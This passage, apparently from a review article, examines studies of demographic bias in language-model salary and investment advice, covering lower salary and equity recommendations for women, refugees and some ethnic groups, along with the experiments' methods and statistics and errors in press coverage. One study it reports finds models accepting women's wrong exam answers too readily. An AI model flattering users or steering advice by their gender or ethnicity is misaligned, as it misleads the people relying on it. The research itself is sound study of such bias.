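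Significant differences appeared in 21 of 100 comparisons for GPT-4o Mini, 26 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 for Qwen 2.5 Plus and 34 for Mixtral 8x22B. These add up to the 111 of 400 mentioned earlier.

Only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between men and women, because each model and job had one comparison by sex, six between ethnic groups and three between migrant labels. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the male and female labels produced significantly different salaries in four of the ten jobs (five fields at two levels): junior business administration, senior law, and medicine at both levels. Salaries differed significantly between ethnic labels in three jobs and between migrant labels in nine.

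The models tended to recommend the highest salaries to expatriates and the lowest to refugees. All three migrant labels can describe someone who has moved to the United States from abroad, but "expatriate" suggests a well-paid professional and "refugee" suggests someone poor. The request already specified the job, the level and the city, so the label seems to have added no relevant fact. A model might assume that a refugee can't risk losing the offer, but the user hadn't said that.

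The effects of these labels also add up. Sorokovikova and colleagues combined the labels with the highest and lowest average recommendations into a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee" and reran the queries. The models recommended significantly higher salaries for the expatriate in 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and level. A typical pair of users would see a smaller difference, because these personas combine the extremes. A chatbot with memory could assemble such a description from earlier conversations, even though few people would describe themselves this way in one message.

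The salary results contrast sharply with the exam results, where only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, but the comparison is not quite fair. The label in the exam experiment described the model ("You are a female"), while the label in the salary experiment described the user. Exam questions also have one right answer, which leaves little room for variation when a model can answer correctly, whereas many salaries are defensible.

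In another of their experiments, which is closer to advice, a male or female user answered an exam question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. Wherever a model's responses differed significantly by sex, it accepted the woman's answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that faulty training has made models too agreeable toward groups that stereotypes usually target. If so, the direction of a bias depends on the task, and the same model can be too agreeable about women's exam answers and still advise women to ask for lower salaries.

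### The $120,000 example

The most dramatic figures in press coverage of this study didn't come from its experiment. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) described OpenAI's o3 model recommending $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man, but the paper's experiment did not include o3. The paper's chart of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers for a senior job in medicine shows salaries from roughly $110,000 to $140,000.

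The article credits its screenshots of the two answers to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's authors, and quotes him on the $120,000 difference. THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), a press release that Yamshchikov's university in Germany issued two weeks earlier, does not mention o3 or any dollar amount, so the figures probably come from a separate demonstration with one answer for each sex. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* then presented them as one of the study's tests.

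*Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a Birchtree blog post criticizing the coverage, makes a different mistake by treating the two figures as the most extreme answers in the study. The blogger also asked o3 the paper's question once for each sex and got a higher figure for the woman, but a comparison of two single answers can easily go either way.

The job title may also have made o3's answers less predictable. Sorokovikova and colleagues used the word "Specialist" because it fits every field, but in medicine it can mean a specialist doctor. When the blogger asked o3 to explain its figure, it discussed the pay of female physicians. If o3 sometimes interpreted the title as a doctor's job and sometimes as a more junior one, its figures could differ enormously for reasons unrelated to the user's sex.

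The university's *European AI ethics in practice* (THWS, 2026) has since said that newer models such as GPT-5 no longer show the problem because their developers have made improvements, but it gives no data for this. Born and colleagues found a significant gap in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the problem had not disappeared from OpenAI's models. GPT-5 itself may have improved, since they tested a different model with a different prompt.

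### Salaries and 25 other terms

Born and colleagues began with open-ended requests, modelled on what mid-career and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each user gave a gender, an age (35 or 45) and one of three jobs: marketing manager, computer systems manager or management consultant. Men got salary recommendations that were on average $2,408 higher than women's, and they got higher ones in all six combinations of age and job.

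The second experiment divided 80,000 requests equally among four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time only first names and pronouns signalled gender. Born and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of $15,915, while the other three averaged only about $2,500.

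A single user would be unlikely to notice such a gap. The gap's Cohen's d ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the four models. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would exceed one for a woman 54 percent of the time at the low end of that range and 65 percent at the high end, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as giving men more flexibility to negotiate, though a range often widens simply because the salary is higher.

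Differences in the other terms were at least as clear. Each model ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, from most to least important. In the table below, an odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher ranking were twice as large for women as for men, and a ratio of 0.5 means they were half as large.

| Term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
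| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

The models ranked ten terms significantly higher for women and fourteen higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The open-ended answers had followed a similar pattern. Health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both sexes, but 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. The models also brought up childcare support, although no user had mentioned having children, and 80 percent of those mentions were in advice to women.

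Born and colleagues then compared these differences with ratings from 500 US adults, who had scored each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). The correlation was −0.71 (95 percent confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). A value of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that the more strongly a term was associated with caregivers, the less the models favoured it for men relative to women. The correlation describes the order of the terms, not the size of the differences, so it would be just as strong if every difference were half as large.

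This correlation is good evidence that the advice follows traditional gender roles. It is much weaker evidence that the models rely on stereotypes instead of accurate guesses, because people's beliefs about who wants parental leave probably overlap with who actually wants it. A better test would survey men and women about how much they value each of the 25 terms, then examine the terms where the stereotype is wrong or exaggerated. If the models followed the stereotype there, accurate guessing couldn't explain it.

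### One number and a full answer

In the first two studies, the models had to reply with only a number. People rarely ask for advice that way, and the oldest version of ChatGPT often ignored the instruction. In the tests by Geiger and colleagues, 64 percent of its replies to graduates were longer than about 100 characters. Some told the user to research local salaries, and some gave a range such as $90,000 to $110,000, which the researchers averaged into a single number.

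The bare-number format can't be the whole cause of the gap, since Born and colleagues also found one in open-ended answers. But the format leaves out the model's reasons, which can matter more than the number. When the Birchtree blogger asked o3 for a brief explanation in bullet points, the model cited surveys in which female doctors earn 15 to 20 percent less than male ones. It therefore suggested opening 5 to 10 percent above the local 75th percentile, which is more than three-quarters of such doctors earn. This was only one answer, but it used the user's sex as a reason to ask for more, and the user could see the adjustment and reject it.

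None of the three studies tested a second message from the user. In a real conversation the user might object to the first figure, mention a competing offer or ask what similar people earn, and the model might ask what the user cares about. These exchanges could shrink the gap, or they could widen it because each new message can contain more cues about who the user is.

### Whether a guess about preferences could explain the gap

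An assumption about users' preferences explains the ranking of parental leave fairly well. Some people value leave highly and others have no use for it. If women want it more often than men do, ranking it higher for women would be accurate on average.

The same explanation works much less well for salary. Almost everyone would rather be paid more for the same job, and someone who asks what figure to open a negotiation with is already trying to get more. Recommending a lower figure to women requires some further assumption about them.

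A chatbot might recommend lower salaries to women because it assumes they will give up pay for flexibility. But being willing to accept less is not a reason to ask for less, because a high opening figure leaves room to concede. Born and colleagues could check this explanation against their existing data, since each model both named a salary and ranked the 25 terms. If the explanation is right, models should recommend lower salaries in answers where they rank flexible work higher, and most of the salary gap should disappear among answers with similar rankings. If most of the gap remained, that would count against the explanation, but even if it disappeared, a stereotype might still be producing both the rankings and the lower salaries.

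The lower figures for women in all three studies might instead reflect an assumption that women are less willing to risk losing the offer. A similar assumption could explain the lower figures for refugees. Candidates do differ in their willingness to take this risk, and a user could correct the assumption in one sentence. This explanation is separate from the possible penalty, discussed earlier, for women who bargain hard.

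Women earn less than men on average, so a model might also suggest a lower figure to a woman because it is typical of what women earn, without guessing at her wishes. The hiring-manager requests count somewhat against this. If the models in that study had linked women with lower pay in general, they should have recommended lower offers to women as well, and they didn't. But this evidence isn't decisive, because training against discrimination may work more reliably against an employer setting pay by sex than when a candidate asks for advice, and "She has a bachelor's degree" may be a weaker cue than a sentence about the user's own pronouns.

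A more explicit request would help to separate these explanations. The candidate could write, "I want the highest base salary I can get. I don't need leave or flexible hours, and I would rather lose this offer than accept a low one." The model should then recommend about the same figure to men and women if the earlier difference came from assumptions about their preferences, but it might not if the difference came from reproducing average pay. None of the three teams ran this test.

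## Investment experiments that also state goals and risk tolerance

Many investment experiments give the model the investor's goal, time horizon and risk tolerance. Unlike the salary experiments, they can therefore test whether stating these facts stops gender and ethnicity cues from changing the advice. A complete test would measure the gap in advice between demographic groups with and without these facts, and check how strongly the model responds to the facts themselves. Two studies from 2026 each do part of this.

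### One word changed in 33 models

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, tested 33 widely used models from five vendors with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap persisted across vendors, model generations and levels of complexity, so a flaw in one company's training can't explain it.

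In the $20,000 example, a difference of 1.8 percentage points is $360. If stocks earned 4 percentage points a year more than the alternative, the woman would end up with about 2 percent less than the man after thirty years. She would also have taken slightly less risk, but she had said she could tolerate large losses.

More detailed information about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. The size of the remaining gap matters because even a rational adviser would keep a small one. If the gap was 1.8 points before the extra information, the earlier formula gives the reliability that would justify each possible size of the remaining gap.

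| Remaining gap in equity share | Share of the original gap | Reliability that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.36 points | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 points | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 points | 83% | 0.17 |

At a reliability of 0.94, the investor's answers are about as informative as the four separate answers in the earlier example, and at 0.17 they are nearly uninformative. A gap that narrows but persists is consistent with every row of the table, so the finding shows that the extra information affected the models' advice, but not that the models used it rationally.

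The kind of information matters too, since stating the investor's income would do little to correct the chatbot's guess about risk tolerance. Researchers could also add irrelevant details of the same length, such as the investor's hobbies. If those narrowed the gap between the advice given to women and men just as much, the longer prompt would only be reducing the influence of the word "woman".

It would also help to measure the model's guess about risk appetite directly, using the method in *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025). Models score an investor's risk appetite, and the researchers check whether the score changes with the investor's gender or country of origin. If a model gave a man and a woman the same score but different portfolios, a guess about risk appetite couldn't explain the difference.

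### Nine facts about each client

In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Agliata and Hasso (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. This type of experiment varies many attributes at once to measure each one's effect. Each prompt told the model to act as a financial adviser, described a client with $200,000 to invest, and asked it to recommend one of three portfolios, with 30, 60 or 90 percent in stocks. The prompt also gave each portfolio's expected return, volatility and worst historical loss.

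The clients differed in risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, age, marital status, type of employment, gender and ethnicity. Only names and pronouns signalled gender and ethnicity, with Sarah Anderson, for example, representing a White woman and Jamal Washington a Black man. The nine attributes allow 17,496 combinations, from which Agliata and Hasso drew 1,000 at random. They submitted each profile to each of the three models five times, for 15,000 answers in all.

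Because the attributes vary independently, the men and women in such a sample have nearly the same mix of goals, incomes and risk tolerances, so any consistent difference in their advice must come from the gender cue. To rank the attributes, Agliata and Hasso fitted a statistical model that predicts the recommended portfolio from all nine. They then removed one attribute at a time and used a chi-squared statistic to measure how much worse the predictions became. If the attributes had no effect, the statistic would average about 1 for gender, 3 for ethnicity and 2 for each of the others.

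| Attribute | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |
| Marital status and dependents | 52 | 50 | 33 |
| Type of employment | 0.4 | 1.7 | 15.9 |
| Ethnicity | 2.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 |

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, so these numbers don't mean that risk tolerance had hundreds or thousands of times as much influence as gender. But risk tolerance clearly had more influence. All three models relied overwhelmingly on risk tolerance and time horizon, and in part of the data a client with a conservative risk tolerance always got the portfolio with the fewest stocks.

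The models followed the client's stated risk tolerance closely, so a demographic gap in these results would be hard to defend as a guess about how much risk the client wants.

The gaps that did appear were small. Unexpectedly, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended more stocks to women than to otherwise identical men, with an odds ratio of 1.44. The estimates for the other two models were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended fewer stocks to Black, Hispanic and Asian clients than to White ones, with odds ratios between 0.63 and 0.69.

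To illustrate these ratios, Agliata and Hasso calculated each model's chance of recommending the 90 percent portfolio to a single, salaried White man of 45 who earns $300,000, has a moderate risk tolerance and is saving for retirement in thirty years. For Claude Opus 4.7, the chance was 17 percent, or 23 percent if the client was a woman. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 37 percent for the White man and 27 to 29 percent for men of the other groups. If the alternative is the 60 percent portfolio, the woman's average equity share is about 1.7 points higher than the White man's with Claude, and the non-White men's is 2.4 to 3 points lower than his with Gemini. The effect would be much smaller for most clients, because Agliata and Hasso deliberately chose a client close to the line between two portfolios.

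### How firm the small effects are

Even these small effects are uncertain. The preprint of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* used one answer per profile and found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. The published version used five answers per profile and found effects. But between 83 and 92 percent of profiles, depending on the model, got the same recommendation all five times, so the extra answers add little new information, yet the tests treat each model's answers as 5,000 independent observations.

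If five repeated answers counted as only one, Claude's statistic for gender would fall from 15.3 to about 3, below the 3.8 needed for significance. This rough correction is probably a little too strict. Agliata and Hasso did allow for the repetition when they tested whether the three models respond differently to gender or ethnicity, and they found no significant difference. The effects in Claude and Gemini aren't yet well established, but they are worth testing on new profiles.

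Another weakness is that each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name. Gemini's apparent response to Hispanic clients was therefore measured with only two names, Carlos and Sofia Rodriguez. Testing more names would show whether the pattern holds for Hispanic clients in general.

The absence of a significant gap does not rule out a small one. Agliata and Hasso calculate that, for GPT 5.5, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gender effect with an odds ratio of 1.51, so they could easily have missed smaller effects. To give the average woman 1.8 points less in stocks, as in Foltyn and Olsson's tests, a model would have to move about 6 percent of women down by one portfolio, but none of the three estimates is in that direction.

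Full information about the client may have removed the gap, which would suggest that the models in the earlier tests were partly guessing at missing details. But the studies differ in other ways. A name is a weaker cue than the word "woman", and the three models may have been better trained to avoid the gap. The conjoint prompts also described the client in the third person, and a model might treat such a client differently from an investor who writes to it directly, as the hiring-manager requests in the salary experiment by Geiger and colleagues suggest.

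The conjoint experiment also can't show how much stating the client's aims shrinks a gap, because every prompt stated them. Agliata and Hasso suggest that future work leave out one financial fact at a time. If gender mattered more when the risk tolerance was missing and hardly at all when it was present, that would be good evidence that the model was guessing risk tolerance from gender. They also suggest asking for an exact percentage in stocks, which could reveal differences too small to move a client from one portfolio to another. Their third suggestion is to describe the client in ordinary prose, since real users say things like "a bit risk-averse", and vaguer wording leaves more room for a stereotype to affect the advice.

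### Age, dependents and the choice of model

Age still had some influence on all three models' recommendations after the client stated a time horizon. A 62-year-old's odds of getting a portfolio with more stocks were 57 to 84 percent lower than a 28-year-old's. Agliata and Hasso note that the horizon should already account for most of what age would reveal, but they consider the remaining caution defensible because an older client with a thirty-year horizon has a shorter life expectancy than a younger one. An older client also has fewer working years to make up a loss, though neither reason applies to ethnicity.

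The effect of marital status is harder to interpret because all the married and divorced clients in the experiment had dependents and none of the single clients did. Dependents are a real financial constraint, so the models may have been responding to them rather than to marital status.

The choice of model affected the advice much more than the client's gender did. All three models gave the same recommendation for only 73 percent of profiles. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended more stocks than GPT 5.5 for 253 of the 1,000 clients and fewer for only three. The average recommendation, calculated from the share of clients who got each portfolio, was about 58 percent in stocks for Claude and 51 percent for GPT 5.5. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended fewer stocks when the client was saving for education rather than retirement, while Claude recommended more.

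Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini found much larger demographic differences in a study published in the *Journal of Financial Planning*. According to Quartz (2026), they gave seven free chatbots the same household scenarios in August 2025 and changed only the race and gender of the head of the household. Some chatbots gave the same advice regardless of race and gender. DeepSeek recommended 75 percent in bonds when the head was an African American man, but 30 percent when the head was a White man or a White woman. Meta AI, however, recommended the highest share of stocks for the African American man's household. These opposite results could reflect either different biases or random variation, so the experiment needs to be repeated many times before anyone relies on them.

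### Whether home country should matter

Nationality is more complicated because where an investor lives often affects the right advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles that differed in risk preference, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. The models generally adjusted risk to suit the investor, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

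Adjusting advice to a stated risk preference is clearly suitable, and so is excluding oil companies for someone who wants sustainable investments. Inexperience is a less certain reason to change the advice. A beginner may need simpler products and a fuller explanation, but inexperience doesn't shorten their time horizon or make losses harder to afford.

Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of discrimination by gender, which may still be compatible with the 1.8-point gap. The profiles stated a risk preference, so the models may have had little left to infer from gender, and a difference of a point or two is easy to miss with only 64 profiles.

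Some of the portfolios showed home bias, which means putting more money into domestic companies than their share of the world market would justify. An investor's home country is relevant because it affects taxes, which funds the investor can buy, and the currency in which they will eventually spend the money, but none of these necessarily justifies concentrating on domestic stocks. An investor whose job and house already depend on the local economy has a reason to hold fewer of them, since a recession could hurt all three at once. The models were therefore right to take the country into account, but at least partly wrong to favor domestic stocks. Human investors have the same bias, so the models probably learned it from what people write about investing.

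An earlier study by Fieberg and Hornuf also found home bias in GPT-4's portfolios, which barely changed with the investor's time horizon. The models in the conjoint experiment responded very strongly to time horizon, so that weakness seems to be gone.

Other evidence suggests that models adjust their advice too little for the user's country. *One Advisor for the Whole World*, a working paper from the German research institute SAFE, presents the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice was nearly uniform, even though the models' explanations mentioned local circumstances. This is compatible with home bias, because a model can recommend 70 percent in stocks everywhere and still favour German companies for Germans.

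The same paper reports that the models failed to account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Stating the facts may therefore not always correct the advice. If a model doesn't use a relevant fact, a gap between groups would persist however reliable that fact is.

Country of residence is also different from nationality or ethnicity. A cleaner test would fix the country where the user lives, pays tax and plans to retire, then change only the stated nationality. Someone settled permanently in Canada should get much the same advice whether they were born in India or Ontario, unless the Indian-born user has assets or tax obligations abroad.

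### Occupations as cues to gender

Some experiments use cues that carry information of their own. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, never mentioned gender. They sent GPT-4, now long superseded, six requests for investment advice from a 30-year-old with $150,000 available, and repeated each one 400 times. The requests formed three pairs with equal incomes:

| Annual income | Stereotypically female occupation | Stereotypically male occupation |
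|---|---|---|
| $41,000 | Pre-school teacher | Construction worker |
| $76,000 | Registered nurse | Web developer |
| $110,000 | Nurse practitioner | Engineering manager |

The advice to people in stereotypically female occupations was less risky, more concerned with avoiding losses, and simpler and more patronising in tone. Etgar and colleagues attribute these differences to the gender that the occupations imply. Occupations are a sensible cue to test because many people mention their job when they ask about money, and few would expect it to reveal anything else.

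But occupation also affects a person's finances. A construction worker may be injured or laid off, a nurse can usually find another job quickly, and a teacher may have a public pension. These differences could justify different portfolios, though not always safer ones for the teacher and the nurse, because people with secure jobs can usually take more risk with their savings. Some of the recommendations, such as healthcare start-ups and trusts that own healthcare property, probably reflect the nurses' work rather than their presumed gender.

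Researchers could separate the effects of gender and occupation by stating both in the request, asking for advice as a male nurse, a female nurse, a male web developer and a female web developer. If the two nurses got the same advice, and it differed from the developers', occupation would explain the difference. The original experiment can't separate the two effects. Its requests also stated no goal or risk tolerance, so it can't show whether the model would have followed them.

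The differences in tone are harder to justify, because job security might affect how much someone should hold in stocks but isn't a reason to patronise them. Nurse practitioners in the United States have graduate degrees, and the one in this experiment earned as much as the engineering manager.

### Invented finances in India

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o for invented Indian users who differed in gender, age, education, employment, district and caste. The prompts did not include how much money these users had. GPT-4o estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings, gave advice, and then estimated the same quantities after the advice. The estimated starting finances therefore changed with the user's demographics, so differences in the final estimates cannot be attributed to the advice alone.

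Mahajan reports that men had 60.1 percent more than women in total before the advice and 46.8 percent more after it. The averages in the paper's results table give smaller gaps, presumably because Mahajan calculated the percentages differently, but they show where the gap comes from. For users described without a caste or district, average wealth, monthly income and savings add up as follows.

| | Before the advice | After the advice | Gain |
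|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277,000 rupees | 369,000 rupees | 92,000 rupees |
| Women | 187,000 rupees | 267,000 rupees | 80,000 rupees |

Most of the final gap of 102,000 rupees between men and women existed before GPT-4o gave any advice. Men gained 12,000 rupees more, but women gained more in proportion to their starting amounts. The gap came mainly from the model's assumption that women were poorer, so someone who saw only the final figures might wrongly conclude that the advice was much worse for women.

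That assumption may be accurate on average. The estimates also rose with education and employment, and state-level estimates closely tracked economic output per person. But the assumption is still a guess about something the user knows and could easily have stated. Because the dataset shows the model's assumptions when the user leaves out the facts, it is more useful in this respect than a study of recommendations alone.

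GPT-4o's assumptions varied just as much by caste. Before giving any advice, it assigned about 197,000 rupees to people in the General category, which receives no caste-based reservations, and about 107,000 to members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official names for groups that include the most disadvantaged. It assigned the most, about 233,000, when the prompt didn't mention caste.

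When the prompt named one of India's 777 districts, the gender gap after the advice fell to 7.9 percent. Some or all of the fall could come from leaving out older users, rather than from better information replacing a stereotype. The users in the district experiment were all the same age, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. GPT-4o gave the average 70-year-old about fifty times the wealth of the average 25-year-old, so older users dominate the averages when ages are mixed. Comparing users of one age with and without a district would show how much of the fall came from naming the district.

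The wording of GPT-4o's advice also differed by gender. It more often steered women toward cautious saving, community support, work from home and basic financial literacy, and men toward investing, professional networking and starting a business. Some of this could follow from the lower wealth it had assigned to women, since a person with little money needs an emergency fund before a stock portfolio. Stating the same wealth, income and savings for both would show how much of the difference remains. Advice to work from home would be especially hard to justify for a woman who hadn't said she wanted to.

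## Real users' money questions with gender or race labels added at random

Researchers wrote the questions in all the investment experiments described so far. Real users ask messier questions that leave out important figures and raise worries no investor profile includes. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore collected money questions from ordinary Americans and randomly added labels such as "I am a woman". This let them separate the effect of who wrote the question, which they call "demand", from the effect of the label, which they call "supply".

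### From a question to a simulated life

Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people, each of whom wrote three short texts for an AI adviser. The first described the writer's situation, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-generated answers and 15 whose texts didn't address these topics, leaving 952. Each respondent's three texts averaged 97 words combined, and about a quarter of respondents gave no numbers.

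A simulation then follows 1,000 invented people from age 22 to at most 90, with random pay changes, job losses and market returns. Each year, the program picks a question from a respondent whose age, income and employment status are similar to the simulated person's. It replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's and sends the text to GPT-5.2, which has no memory of earlier years. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the written advice into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment. The simulated person follows the advice exactly.

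In the paper's example, a simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved, 26 percent of it in stocks. The question came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without giving up savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15 to 25 percent of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safer assets, which raised the share in stocks to 45 percent.

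### The gap at age 60

Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation once with only women's questions and once with only men's, with identical job losses, pay shocks and market returns. Women's questions led to about $60,000 (4.1 percent) less wealth at age 60. GPT-5.2 advised both groups to save almost the same amount, so the gap came mainly from investment. The average equity share between ages 22 and 60 was 2.94 percentage points lower with women's questions.

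The $60,000 gap depends on people following a chatbot's advice every year for decades, which few will do. The simulation may also exaggerate the gap because it updates the income and savings in each question but not the debts and worries. About 40 percent of the people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings (Blumberg 2026, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*), whereas many of the simulated people retired with more than $1 million. A simulated 55-year-old with a large portfolio may therefore still ask about credit card bills. If women's questions mention debt more often, these outdated debts will lower their equity share for longer than debt would in real life.

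Even so, most people in the survey would gain from the advice by the usual standards of financial economics. A third of them owned no stocks, and their average equity share was around 30 percent. Following one round of advice would raise that share by about 5 percentage points.

### The labels and the regression

For the label experiment, Choukhmane and colleagues kept the 83 percent of questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Each time the simulation used one of these questions, the program randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the beginning. The label therefore didn't match the writer's gender about half the time, for both men and women.

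They then estimated this equation for people of working age:

change in equity share = β_D × FemaleAuthor + β_S × FemaleLabel + δ + ε

The equity share here counts only diversified stock funds. GPT-5.2's advice is mostly about where to put new savings and seldom about rearranging existing holdings, so the level of the equity share depends heavily on earlier years' advice. The equation therefore uses the change in this share over the year.

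FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the question and 0 if a man did, so β_D is the author effect among questions with the same label. FemaleLabel is 1 if the added sentence was "I am a woman", so β_S is the label effect among questions by writers of the same gender. The term δ gives each group of similar age, income and employment status its own baseline, so the equation compares questions only within a group. The term ε covers everything else that affects the recommendation, including chance.

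The table shows the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the experiment with the labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White", again leaving out questions that revealed the user's race.

| Comparison | Author effect | Label effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.21) |
| Black and White | +0.66 (0.21) | +0.03 (0.18) | +0.69 (0.28) |
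| Asian and White | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) | −0.81 (0.31) |

A man's question labelled "I am a woman" gets an equity share 0.54 percentage points lower than the same question labelled "I am a man". When both are labelled "I am a man", a woman's question gets a share 0.96 points lower than a comparable man's question. A woman's question labelled "I am a woman" gets a share 1.50 points lower than a comparable man's question labelled "I am a man". For the 26-year-old in the example, who has about $42,000 after the year's saving, the label alone would move about $230 out of stocks.

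Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the total effect to the author and one-third to the label. But the label's share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half if the errors in the two estimates are independent, as the standard error of the total suggests.

The label effect is the more reliable of the two estimates because the program assigned the labels at random tens of thousands of times. The author effect depends on which 789 people's questions qualified, and those men and women may differ in ways the age, income and employment groups don't capture. The equation also assumes that a label has the same effect on men's and women's questions. If "I am a woman" mattered more before a question about household bills than before one about trading strategy, the single figure of 0.54 would not show that.

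Labelling the user a woman had no measurable effect on the recommended share in individual stocks, cryptocurrency, gold and similar assets, so GPT-5.2 did not steer everyone labelled a woman away from every kind of risk. It did recommend 0.19 points less of these assets in answer to questions from women than to questions from men, a sizeable difference when the usual allocation is about 1 percent. The label's estimated effect on the saving rate was −1.76 points with a standard error of 1.64, which is compatible with no effect but also with a fairly large one.

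The experiment used GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra showed much the same general pattern of advice, but the published author and label effects are for GPT-5.2 alone. The label effect is smaller than the 1.8-point gap Foltyn and Olsson found with questions they wrote themselves.

### Why the labels don't explain the $60,000

The July 2026 version of the paper states that the experiment does not decompose the lifetime gap, so the one-third figure can't be used to conclude that the label costs women $20,000. Vereckey makes this kind of claim in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from the business school where three of the four researchers work, which attributes two-thirds of the gap in wealth to wording and one-third to the label.

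One reason is that the label experiment measures a change in a single year's advice, while the $60,000 builds up over almost four decades. Small yearly differences can accumulate because GPT-5.2 rarely tells people to rebalance, but the total needn't be proportional to the yearly differences. The other reason is that most of the questions behind the $60,000 had no gender label. GPT-5.2 could still have guessed the writer's gender from the wording, and a guess may affect the advice less than a stated gender would. Adding a label partly replaces that guess, so the two experiments measure different things.

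A direct test would be expensive to run. The program could keep each simulated person's label fixed for life, use the same set of questions for everyone, and compare wealth at 60 between labels. The difference would be the label's lifetime effect.

### A bias smaller than the random variation

Choukhmane and colleagues also sent each respondent's original question, unchanged, through the whole process five times. The median standard deviation was 6.5 points for the recommended equity share and $3,220 for recommended yearly spending. Most of this variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice each time. When GPT-5 Mini translated the same written advice five times, the figures were 1.6 points and $335.

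The label effect of 0.54 points is about a twelfth of that 6.5-point variation. If the answers follow a normal distribution, two answers to the same question typically differ by about 7 points, and the answer to a question labelled "man" would recommend more stocks than the answer to one labelled "woman" about 52 times in 100, so a user who tried each label once would learn almost nothing. With 30 runs of each version, the number in the Denver salary experiment, the standard error would still be 1.7 points, three times the size of the effect. A user would need roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with a single question.

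For one woman asking once, random variation therefore matters more than the bias. It could easily move $2,700 of the 26-year-old's savings into or out of stocks, compared with $230 for the label. But random variation raises the stock allocation for some people and lowers it for others, so it mostly cancels out across a large group, while the bias remains. If a million women with the same savings followed the advice, they would hold about $230 million less in stocks in total than if they had used the male label. If stocks earned 4 percentage points a year more than the alternative, the women would earn about $9 million a year less, or $9 each.

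The loss per person is small, but it matters because so many people consult the same few models. Human advisers also treat men and women differently, but one adviser's habits affect only that adviser's clients. Complaints are unlikely to reveal the bias, so detecting it requires an experiment with thousands of answers.

### Whether the author effect is legitimate tailoring

The author effect is larger than the label effect, but it is harder to call unfair because women wrote more about debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions, while men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies. Blumberg adds that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", and that questions with such words drew advice to keep more money in safe or easily accessible assets. Someone with high-interest credit card debt should usually pay it off before buying stocks, so at least part of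 the author effect is probably legitimate tailoring.

GPT-5.2 seemed to respond sensibly to much of what people wrote. With income, wealth and age held constant, the recommended saving rate was about 4 points higher and the equity share 2 points lower when a question mentioned economic worries such as inflation or a recession, and the saving rate was about 10 points lower when it mentioned financial hardship. An economist would expect changes in these directions.

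Women also told the model about as much as men did. Their texts averaged 98 words and men's 95, and 75 percent of women included a number, compared with 78 percent of men.

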